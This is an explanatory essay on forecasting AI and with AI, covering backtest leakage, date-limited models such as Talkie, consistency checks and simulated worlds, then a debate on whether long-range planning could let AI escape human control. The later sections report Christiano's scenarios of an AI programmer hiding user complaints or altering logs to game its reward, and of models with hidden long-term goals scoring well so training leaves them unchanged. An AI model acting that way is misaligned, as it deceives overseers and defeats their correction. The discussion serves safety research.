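Shared assumptions have already misled forecasters about AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of the failures it lists is from summer 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Metaculus forecasters made a similar mistake when they gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the site's cup.

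These two forecasts looked only months ahead, so lead time can't be the whole explanation. Another cause may be the usual method, in which good forecasters tend to start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for what is unusual about the present. This works while the future resembles the past, but in a field that is changing quickly it can underestimate the chance of something that has never happened, because the base rate for such an event is zero.

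Extending a trend can produce better forecasts, but the forecaster has to choose the right trend. GPT-5 had a task horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025. From there, METR's original doubling time of seven months would have predicted a longest horizon of about 7 hours in March 2026. The doubling time since 2024, 89 days, would have predicted about 19 hours. The actual figure was at least 16 hours, so the faster trend was much closer.

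Forecasters who trust a big idea or a steep curve usually do worse than those who start from base rates, because most steep curves flatten and the right trend is easy to pick only in hindsight. AI may be an exception for now because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Scaling laws don't guarantee that companies will keep paying for more computing power, so forecasts based on them also depend on predicting what companies will do.

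Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that forecasters' misses between 2022 and 2026 may need no special explanation. Forecasters who give many events a 5% chance should expect 5% of them to happen. AI abilities also tend to improve together, so a forecaster who underestimates general progress will be wrong about mathematics, programming and forecasting at the same time. On this view, the misses amount to one large error, and future forecasts could as easily overestimate progress.

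A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent errors. With 20 errors and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. The AI questions in the 2022 tournament fit this description well, because the same people answered them all within a few months and shared a view of how fast AI would advance. Lists of failed forecasts have the further problem that their authors look for failures, so the lists can't show how often forecasters were right.

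The reply is less convincing for errors in successive years, because forecasters in 2024 knew they had been too cautious in 2022 and could have adjusted. If they had learned fully from earlier mistakes, each new error should have been about equally likely to be in either direction, and the chance of underestimating progress five years in a row would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The true probability is higher because forecasts made in one year partly overlap with those made in the next. If forecasters did err in the same direction every year, they probably adjusted too little, but five years is a short record.

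Even if the misses count as one error, people who rely on long-range forecasts have little reason to be reassured. A wrong assumption about AI would affect forecasts of employment, electricity use and economic growth for 2040 all at once. Averaging the views of many forecasters wouldn't remove the error if they all shared the assumption.

Telling an AI forecaster to assume faster progress doesn't seem to solve the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system asked to do this gives higher estimates on every question about AI, without really working out what else would change.

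## Testing long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome

To score long-range forecasts without waiting years, researchers usually run a backtest, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. For example, they might ask it to forecast the next ten years as if it were January 2016. They could score its answers the same day, but the scores are valid only if the system has no information about those ten years.

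### Leaks from search results and questions

A test should limit forecasters to information published by the forecast date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* explains that a quarter's economic growth is still a fair question after the quarter has ended, as long as nobody has published the figure. An agent that searches the web therefore needs pages exactly as they stood on the forecast date. Search engines can't guarantee this, partly because websites update pages without changing the date on them.

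Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. An agent using this search to forecast the winner could have found the answer in the results.

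Even after a filter discards pages that mention later events, the order of the remaining search results can reveal information about those events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused this ranking, but a search for old pages still uses today's search engine. A search that only matches words would avoid the problem, but the pages it found would probably be less useful.

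A backtest can also leak answers through its choice of questions, because it includes only those that have already resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a 2025 backtest includes this question, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Other long-range questions are biased toward yes. One question set included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which only a yes could have settled years early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set needed no forecasting for this reason. In another set, at least 10% were trivial once the forecaster knew when they had resolved.

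The proposed remedy is to keep a question only if researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. For a ten-year question, the full ten years must have passed. The 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders met this condition without hindsight, because people answered its questions at the start.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a further bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Companies that close also drop out of the news, so a set written this way will contain few questions about their later revenue.

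### Hindsight in the model itself

Even without a search engine, a language model may have read about the outcome in training, as GPT-4 Turbo probably had in the backtest of its inflation forecasts. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, developed a test for this. We can write any outcome as

y = m + ε

where m is the best forecast from the information available at the time and ε is the irreducible error. No forecast based only on that information can correlate with ε. If a model's forecasts do, the model has information from later.

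Researchers can't normally separate ε from m, so Sarkar and Vafa looked for outcomes that are almost entirely ε and chose very close elections. They gave Llama 2 70B, a language model from 2023, the biographies of the two leading candidates in races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022, and told it to use only information from before election day. Even when the winning margin was between 0.5% and 2%, the model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. If such races are close to coin tosses, a model without hindsight should be right about half the time.

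Researchers gave an AI model extracts from 1,000 calls that companies held with investors between September and November 2019, and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. Even when told to consider only information up to the call, the model mentioned "COVID-19", a name that didn't exist yet, in 6.8% of its answers, compared with 12.2% without that instruction. The instruction roughly halved these obvious leaks of later knowledge, but others are harder to spot. The model mentioned pandemics, disease outbreaks or supply chains in 26.6% of its answers for 2020, compared with 19.7% when it predicted risks for 2019 from calls a year earlier. Supply-chain problems are an ordinary business risk, so nobody could tell from a single answer whether the model had used hindsight.

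Testing whether a model can predict close elections can reveal hindsight but can't rule it out, because a model that fails may still remember other outcomes. Removing names from the text doesn't reliably prevent hindsight. GPT-4 identified the company in 70% of extracts from which Sarkar and Vafa had removed its name.

### What models know about their own cutoffs

A researcher might instead ask the model which outcomes it already knows and leave those out. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model had to choose the right value from three or four options. In some versions of the question, it also had to state whether it knew the answer or was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could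 get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining questions, guessing would give an accuracy of about 27%.

GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. It still got 75% right on facts from before its knowledge cutoff that it had claimed not to know. Leaving out only the facts it claimed to know would therefore not remove its hindsight.

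Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date didn't help. When the researchers told GPT-5 that it was 31 December 2020, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "predicted" exactly the right price, $55.51. The table shows how a past date affected four models.

| Model | Claimed to know, no date | Claimed to know, past date | Correct, no date | Correct, past date |
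|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |

GPT-5 would have looked like an excellent forecaster in a backtest. Its supposed predictions were right 82% of the time for the period it knew about and 39% of the time for later facts. Because 39% is still above chance, some of the correct answers probably came from following trends rather than from memory.

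Developers' stated cutoffs can be too late or too early. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer stated, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff. A stated cutoff that is too late only makes researchers discard usable test data, but one that is too early does more harm, because the model's training data may include the outcomes it is asked to predict. *Re-Search* (2026) cites an audit that put the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025, about two months later than its developer's description of the data suggests.

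Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as a safe limit, because a fixed model can't have learned about anything that happened later. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that leaves little more than a year of events. A ten-year backtest needs a model trained only on text written more than ten years ago.

### Models trained on text up to a date

The AI researcher Owain Evans proposed building such models in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. A model trained on text up to 2019, for example, could forecast events up to 2024. Evans would test whether it could predict the pandemic and, given the first reports of it, the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong.

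Evans expects two main difficulties. First, a leading model might need 50 trillion words of text and cost $200 million to train, though developers could save money by training one model up to a date, keeping a copy, and continuing with later text. Second, even text written before that date contains some information about the future, because people preserve what later turns out to matter.

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models with monthly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of web text. They scored close to ordinary models of similar size on general language tests, but were behind on several tasks. Investment portfolios chosen using the models' representations of text performed nearly as well as those based on models trained on later text.

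This suggests that a model can extract useful economic signals without hindsight. But portfolio returns don't show whether a model's probabilities are accurate, or how their accuracy changes with lead time. A monthly series of models is well suited to measuring both, because researchers could ask the models from 2014, 2019 and 2023 the same question about 2024, so that only the lead time changed.

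For now, size is a serious limitation. Qian and colleagues tested 11 smaller date-limited models, which got only 27% to 29% of the economic facts right even for the years their training covered, about what guessing would give. When a model knows so little about the past, its failure to predict the future doesn't show that the future was unpredictable.

### Talkie and the surprise test

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, went back much further. They trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They then gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature and measured how surprising it found each one:

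surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

Here P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to the exact wording. If surprise rises by 0.1 for a 100-byte description, the wording is about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) less probable. Talkie's surprise rose for events after its cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models tested included Talkie and the team's own TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. Surprise began to rise around the cutoff of each date-limited model but stayed flat for a modern model. The rise therefore probably reflects what each model was trained on rather than a general difficulty in describing recent events.

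But a report's wording can be surprising to a model that predicted the event. A model trained on text from before 1931 has never seen the word "Sputnik", so a report of the launch would score as surprising even if the model had predicted satellites. Levine and colleagues took the idea for their test from research on how language changes. In that research, *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) shows that "cell" appeared mostly in contexts about biology or buildings in the 1990s, but also in contexts about phones by the 2000s.

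Another problem is that all the events in the test happened. A model that gave every description a high probability, including those of events that never happened, would score very well. A fairer test would compare two descriptions with the same words but different outcomes, such as "Truman defeats Dewey" and "Dewey defeats Truman" for the American election of 1948. If a model gave them probabilities of 2⁻⁶⁰ and 2⁻⁶¹, the first would be twice as likely as the second, which implies a 67% chance for Truman. Researchers could calculate a Brier score from many such pairs.

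*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, provides evidence that style affects the probabilities models assign to answers. Some modern models did worse than chance when they had to give the highest probability to an authentic old answer, because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability. Talkie did best on this test, but when models had to write their own answers, its conversational version scored only 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

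### Leakage and scale in Talkie

Some later information got into Talkie's training text, for instance through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its developers also used modern Claude models to train the conversational version, which may have added modern assumptions.

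Leakage lowers a model's surprise at later events, which makes the model seem able to predict further ahead than it can. It may also have affected the shape of Talkie's curve. If most of the leaked text was about the 1930s and 1940s, it would have kept surprise low for those decades and made the rise in the 1950s and 1960s look sharper.

Even careful filtering misses some modern text. Luo and colleagues traced one leaked answer in their model, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a multi-volume publication. The filter had used the date when the series began, so later volumes got through.

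When asked to explain events from after its cutoff, Talkie's conversational version succeeded for only 0.9% of them by a lenient standard. This is only partly reassuring, because by the same standard it could explain just 53% of events from before its cutoff. Some leaked information from after the cutoff may therefore affect the probabilities it gives to text without appearing in its answers.

The age of the text also limits what Talkie can learn, because software has to transcribe scanned pages and makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

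The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model, Talkie, described a 2026 in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so this looks more like an imitation of older books than a forecast. Talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely. A better model trained on the same text might have detected signs of one, so Talkie's failure doesn't show that the war was unpredictable in 1930.

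Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticises the announcement for making claims about prediction without giving researchers the evidence to reproduce them. Levine and colleagues call the surprise test an early attempt, and plan to measure how forecasts improve with model size and worsen with lead time. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting only as a possible use of their model. There seems to be no published study yet that scores a historical model's probabilities against what happened.

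### Forecasts that contradict one another

Researchers can find some errors in a forecast for 2036 now, without a backtest, by checking whether its probabilities are consistent. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that a shop's supplier will fail by 2036 and, when asked separately, an 80% chance that it won't. These probabilities add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. Lowering each by five percentage points, to 25% and 75%, reduces the sum of their Brier scores (squared errors) by 0.005 whether or not the supplier fails. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each reduces the summed score by d²/2.

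Similar checks apply to other related forecasts. The probabilities for all possible winners of an election must add up to 100%, and the supplier can't be more likely to fail by 2030 than by 2036. Mantic's method of describing scenarios prevents the second contradiction, but many systems answer each question separately.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing contradictions makes forecasts more accurate. For each question, a language model wrote several logically related questions, and GPT-5.1 answered them all using a search engine. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning and revise the probabilities together. They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts for this method and for simpler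 ones. Negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Adjusting to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other made it worse. The trained model was the most accurate, though it left some contradictions in place. Much of its advantage came from reading the reasoning behind the forecasts. Without that reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Unlike the probabilities alone, the reasoning may show which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence.

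Forecasts can also be consistent and badly wrong. If a system assumes that a supplier has a 1% risk of failing each year, it will give a 22% chance of failure within 25 years, and its forecasts for shorter periods will be consistent with that. If the real risk is 5% a year, the chance over 25 years is 72%. Comparing the system's forecasts with each other would not reveal the mistake. Consistency checks are therefore better at rejecting long-range forecasts than at confirming them. Yuan and colleagues' questions also resolved within months, so their result doesn't show how much the method would improve forecasts for 2036.

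### Simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers can produce the outcomes themselves. Freeciv is a free strategy game in which players build civilisations over hundreds of turns. A forecaster could study a game at turn 50 and give probabilities for what will happen at turns 60, 100 and 200, and researchers could score them as soon as the computer had played the remaining turns. The forecaster couldn't have read about the outcome, because those turns hadn't been played when it made its forecast.

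Researchers can also replay the game from the same point. Suppose they do this 100 times with different random events, and a certain city falls in 30 of the games. Its chance of falling is about 30%, with a standard error of under five percentage points. If a forecaster who can see the full state of the game at that point says 40%, about 0.01 of the expected Brier score is error that a better forecast could remove, and about 0.21 is irreducible. Real events happen only once, so nobody can separate the two for a single real-world forecast.

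Replays also make it harder to win by gambling. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster can top a real benchmark by betting on one result of a major election and making every related forecast fit it. If two results are equally likely, this works half the time. Over many replays, the gambler would lose to a forecaster who gave honest probabilities.

Replays can test conditional forecasts too. Researchers could start every replay from the same turn, have one player declare war in half of them, and check whether the two halves differ as the forecaster predicted.

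ForecastBench-Sim shows that researchers can build a forecasting benchmark from a simulated game world. But the game has fixed rules, so nothing can happen that its designers didn't allow for, whereas real long-range forecasts often fail because of new kinds of events. A language model may also have read guides to the game. And a turn has no fixed equivalent in real time, so if a forecaster loses its skill after 100 turns, we still don't know how many years ahead it could predict a war or an election.

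## Whether long-range planning would give AI an advantage

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that if AI systems can't plan much better than people over long periods, people might keep control of them even if the systems are better at nearly everything else. Barak and Edelman use "3-dimensional chess" to mean long strategies too intricate for any person to follow, and they doubt that such strategies work outside games.

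### AI chief executives and AI advisers

Barak and Edelman accept that AI systems will eventually far outperform today's people in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a system with goals years away. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result, such as a bridge design or a program that passes its tests, on its own merits. Long-term goals, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, require planning around many people's reactions, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

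They argue that people would lose control only if two hypotheses are true: that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, and that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. If the second is false, people can defend themselves with short-term systems that are just as powerful. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by short-term AI, rather than unaided people.

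Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. In the first, a human chief executive employs AI engineers and advisers. An adviser might simulate selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase market share, and the human would decide whether to do it. An AI runs the second firm and follows a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm sticks to it. The owners have to trust the AI blindly, like a chess player told to sacrifice a queen for reasons that depend on an enormous tree of possible moves. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would help a firm.

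The line between the two kinds of goal is less clear than the essay suggests. One reader pointed out that scientists also pursue long programmes whose value is uncertain for years. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, worry mainly about the next quarter's results.

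### Diminishing returns at long range

The essay's main claim is that better information processing helps less the further ahead a system predicts. At short range, a sophisticated model can far outperform a simple one. Further ahead, chaos and other people's unpredictable behaviour make both models less accurate, until neither does better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite weather and economic forecasts as examples. They also cite Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters skip questions regular enough for a simple rule to answer or too unpredictable for any method to help, and work on those in between.

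How quickly a better forecaster's advantage disappears depends on what they are predicting. Suppose one forecaster captures all the predictable variance in a shop's yearly sales and another captures only half. If each year's sales have a correlation of 0.9 with the next year's, the better forecaster explains 40 percentage points more of the variance one year ahead, but only 6 points more ten years ahead. If the correlation is 0.99, the lead is 49 points at one year and still 41 at ten.

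Tetlock's 25-year study found that specialists on nuclear weapons still forecast better than others 25 years ahead, while specialists on borders had no advantage at any lead time. The nuclear result is a counterexample to the idea that more knowledge always stops helping within a few years, although it depends on few events and expertise is not the same as computing power.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the essay misapplies chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within limits, such as the weather, information about the starting state eventually becomes useless. Wealth and technology have no such limits on the relevant timescale, and both have grown for centuries without levelling off. She argued that this leaves room for an AI to plan better than people over long periods.

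Barak replied that a simple rule can predict the steady part of such growth about as well as a complex one, and that the rest is noise in the long run. Kosoy answered that many processes run at once, some slow and some fast, and that a planner could begin with the slow ones and work back to what it should do today.

Barak's reply is stronger against the claim that AI would forecast better than people than against the claim that it would plan better. Two firms may agree that the market for a product will grow by 5% a year, yet only one may find a way to capture most of that growth. A commenter on the essay added that an AI needs only one long strategy that beats people, so general doubts about such strategies don't rule out the danger.

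### Chief executives' test scores

If long-range decisions depended heavily on the ability to process information, people with exceptional ability should end up making them. Barak and Edelman test this with Dal Bó and colleagues' figures for Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. The table gives average cognitive scores in standard deviations above the mean.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
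|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

The average head of a large company scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. The essay argues that if information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. In its view, it is implausible that companies would pay so much and still systematically choose the wrong people.

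The scores support a weaker conclusion, that cognitive ability is one of many traits that matter for success as a chief executive. Suppose that success depends equally on 16 unrelated traits, including cognitive ability, and that companies choose the best 0.1% of people overall. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the combined measure but only 0.84 on each trait, almost exactly the Swedish executives' average of 0.85.

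In the same example, raising someone's cognitive ability by ten standard deviations would raise their combined score by 2.5. Nobody knows whether the benefit would continue that far, because no such people exist. The table can't settle this, but heads of larger companies did score higher in it. We would expect the opposite if ability mattered less as decisions became more far-reaching.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who discussed the essay with its authors, thought this was its weakest point. He noted that different mental abilities are only modestly correlated, that executives rely on a lot of experience, and that companies choose them imperfectly. If anything, he took their high pay and above-average scores as evidence that ability has a large effect on company performance. Edelman agreed that the point might be the weakest, and said the lack of good evidence was a major source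 of his uncertainty. He added that even if smarter executives would do better, short-term AI might supply what current executives lack.

### Whether people with short-range AI could keep up

Second, the essay claims that developers may be able to extract powerful short-term parts from a long-term system. For example, the chess program Stockfish improved by borrowing ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by reinforcement learning. Barak and Edelman also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For instance, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, though it took thousands of years to discover. People might therefore be able to check an AI's plan even if they could never have devised it.

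Christiano didn't think Stockfish was a successful example of extraction and knew of no compelling one. Edelman agreed that extraction would probably be extremely hard. Barak thought developers would more likely train systems on short-term goals from the start and have to make sure that long-term goals don't develop by accident.

In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. Their argument depends on people continuing to contribute to such teams in business and politics. That may well happen, because a chess program sees the whole board and knows every rule, while an executive faces hidden information and people who may not cooperate.

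The human-run firm may also benefit from greater trust. Barak argued that people would keep an AI out of power unless it were much better than a human leader, because they would doubt that it shared their interests. Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a person, or pay someone to act as its public face.

### Short training tasks and long-term goals

The other four claims concern how developers build AI. One is that performance depends on data and computing power in regular ways, which limits how far a system can improve itself by rewriting its own software. Christiano replied that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. He guessed, conservatively, that doubling research effort cuts the power needed to a quarter. Limited hardware would therefore slow self-improvement but not set a fixed limit on it.

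Another claim is that learning becomes much harder as the reward moves further away, because every extra step is another chance to reach a dead end. With a 1% risk of a dead end at each of 500 steps, only about one attempt in 150 gets any reward to learn from. With a 0.1% risk, about 61% do, so learning is much easier for an agent that already makes few mistakes. A language model that has learned from people's writing starts with many useful skills, so it doesn't have to discover a long sequence of actions by trial and error. Intermediate rewards also help, as they did in Dota.

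Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. They also expect most of a system's abilities to come from training rather than from experience on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year, while a system might train on a trillion. The essay equates this with 5 million years of reading. By its own figures the answer is 500,000 years, which still supports the claim that training would provide far more data than experience on the job.

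Barak and Edelman's last claim is that a system trained on a short-term objective will reliably develop a long-term goal only if the goal is linked to that objective. Suppose an AI programmer writes tests that will later be used on its own code. It could write a faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and collect easy rewards later. Barak and Edelman argue that it has no reason to do this if training rewards each task separately. They compare this with GPT-3, which doesn't fill pages with "blah", even though each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

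The MONA experiment in which a model wrote its own tests supports this reasoning but also shows how heavily it depends on its premise. Developers who reward an AI for completing a whole project give it a reason to prepare early for later rewards.

### Christiano's two routes to danger

Christiano agreed that AI's comparative advantage will probably be in short, well-defined tasks. His main objection was that AI systems could become dangerous even if they don't plan better than people over long periods. Developers might produce a system with a long-term goal without asking for one.

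In one scenario, developers judge an AI programmer by results because they learn more from running code than from reading it. They might count how many users complain in the first hour after the AI changes a website. But the AI can get a good score by hiding complaints or altering the logs. Developers discover some of these tricks weeks later, label them as failures, and train the AI on the labeled examples.

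An AI trained against tampering may learn to stop, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later. In the second case, its effective horizon has grown from an hour to weeks. Each time developers catch a longer deception and train against it, they may extend the horizon further. Eventually, only deceptions that people can't detect or reverse would remain.

Selection could have the same effect even without training on the failures. Christiano imagined that 5% of systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95% have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them. If developers catch and discard half of the remaining tamperers in each round, systems with long-term goals make up 63% of the survivors after five rounds. The developers would see less tampering each round and might conclude that their systems were becoming safer.

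In Christiano's other route, which Carlsmith also examines, a model with a long-term goal scores well so that training doesn't change the goal. Christiano argued that a great many long-term goals would lead to good short-term performance in this way, while only a narrow range of short-term goals would. He called this route speculative but plausible.

He guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods, and a 25% chance that the second route would become serious and resist simple fixes. He put the overall chance of an AI takeover at about 10% to 20%.

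Edelman answered the first argument by saying that the problem could get that far only if companies ignored it. A company that employs a dishonest AI suffers much of the harm itself, as it would with a dishonest employee. Some tampering would also fail and alarm people before any disaster. Another participant replied that the easiest response to an early failure is to train away the visible behaviour. Each company could gain from doing this while the danger to everyone grew, much as doctors overuse antibiotics.

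On the second argument, Edelman doubted that training would favor a long-term goal. A system with the right short-term goal can improve directly over many episodes, while one with an unrelated long-term goal has to work out in each episode how to earn a good score. He also argued that the essay's second hypothesis requires this deception to happen almost every time, because otherwise people could use the systems that weren't deceptive. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be less dangerous, but thought people might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive.

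Barak proposed dividing the work. One AI would suggest a feature that should make a website faster, another would write it, a third would look for bugs, and people would check whether it did make the website faster. None of the AIs would need a plan to dominate the market. Christiano liked the approach but wasn't sure it would work if the AIs knew far more than the people in charge. He compared that situation to a layperson settling a technical argument between two senior engineers at Amazon.

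Barak also argued that a deceptive AI that planned no better than people would be one more ambitious actor in a world that already has many. This is reassuring if AI systems have competing goals, but less so if most of the effective ones would gain from cooperating against people, because people would depend on those same systems for protection.

### Correcting course instead of predicting

A planner doesn't need an accurate forecast of the distant future if it can keep adjusting to what happens. In backgammon, players roll dice every turn, so even the best program can't predict where the pieces will be twenty turns later, but it can choose a good move for each roll. A small short-range advantage can produce a reliable long-range result. For example, a player with a 55% chance of winning each game has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 games, and about a 99% chance of winning most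 of 501.

The same applies to running a shop. Suppose that monthly demand for coats changes each month by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 coats. After t months, the typical error of a forecast made at the start is

10 × √t

If an agent ordering coats for a shop forecasts demand when the shop opens, its typical error is about 35 coats after a year and 110 after ten years, so it would do badly if it fixed ten years of orders in advance. If it sees last month's demand before each order, its typical error is only 10 coats, whether the shop has been open for a month or a decade.

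Even if nobody can predict ten years ahead, an agent could still have an advantage in pursuing a ten-year goal, because it can take steps that help in most possible futures, such as saving money, gathering information and winning allies.

But a planner that corrects its course makes many short-range decisions, and Barak and Edelman expect people to have excellent AI help with those. In the discussion, Barak gave the example of a self-driving car that crosses the United States by completing many short trips. He thought an AI that worked independently for long periods would consist of parts that each made progress people could understand. Christiano likewise saw much of planning as short-range thinking applied to questions about the distant future. He and Barak disagreed more about whether people could supervise a long plan than about how it would work.

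The AI-run firm could still gain an advantage by acting faster. If the shop's owner approves new orders only once a quarter, the typical error in the third month is 17 coats instead of 10. An AI that tracks sales constantly and orders without approval avoids that extra error. The human-run firm could also let its short-range AI place orders automatically, but people lose some control with each decision they automate.

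Course correction helps less with decisions that are hard to undo, such as signing a ten-year lease or building a factory in the wrong country, so those decisions still depend on long-range forecasts. It also requires the agent to notice its mistakes in time. If the effects of a decision appear only after five years, frequent checks during the first four won't help much.

### Patience and the ownership of capital

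An agent might also gain an advantage over the long run just by saving more. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the economist Frank Ramsey argued that if people discount the future at different rates, the thriftiest would eventually own all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence level.

Robert Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (1980). His households live forever, discount the future exponentially at different rates, and know what wages and interest rates will be. They can't borrow against future wages, and nobody takes away what they own. In the steady state, the interest rate equals the discount rate of the most patient household. Everyone else discounts the future faster than savings grow, so they spend their savings and then live on their wages.

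A simpler example shows how quickly a gap can open. Suppose two agents each start with £1 million, earn 5% a year and have no wages. One has a discount factor γ of 0.98 and the other 0.95. If an agent's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its spending, the best policy is to spend a share 1 − γ of its wealth each year and save the rest. Its wealth then changes according to

wealth next year = 1.05 × γ × wealth this year

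The patient agent's wealth grows by 2.9% a year, while the other's shrinks by 0.25%.

| Years | Patient agent | Impatient agent | Patient agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.00 million | £1.00 million | 50% |
| 10 | £1.33 million | £0.98 million | 58% |
| 25 | £2.04 million | £0.94 million | 69% |
| 50 | £4.18 million | £0.88 million | 83% |
| 100 | £17.44 million | £0.78 million | 96% |

The return stays at 5% in this example. In Becker's model it falls as capital accumulates, and with these two agents it would settle at about 2%.

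The patient agent gets ahead here without better forecasts, so the essay's argument about chaos doesn't apply. But the impatient agent would keep pace if it had the skill to earn 8.3% a year instead of 5%, which good short-range tools might make possible.

Bad forecasts can also cancel out the advantage of patience. Suppose that every year both agents bet all their savings on a yes-or-no event, splitting the money between the two outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. If the true chance of the event is 50% and the impatient agent knows this, the patient agent loses its whole advantage by believing the chance is about 62%.

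The assumptions matter even more when one of the agents is an AI. Today an AI system's earnings belong to its owner, who can spend them. An AI's patience would matter mainly if it controlled the money in practice or if the law let it own property. Governments can also change the result through taxes. In the example, a yearly tax of about 3% on the patient agent's wealth would keep the two agents' wealth equal. A capital advantage that takes 50 years to become large is also a slow way to gain power, unless the agent earns higher returns as well.

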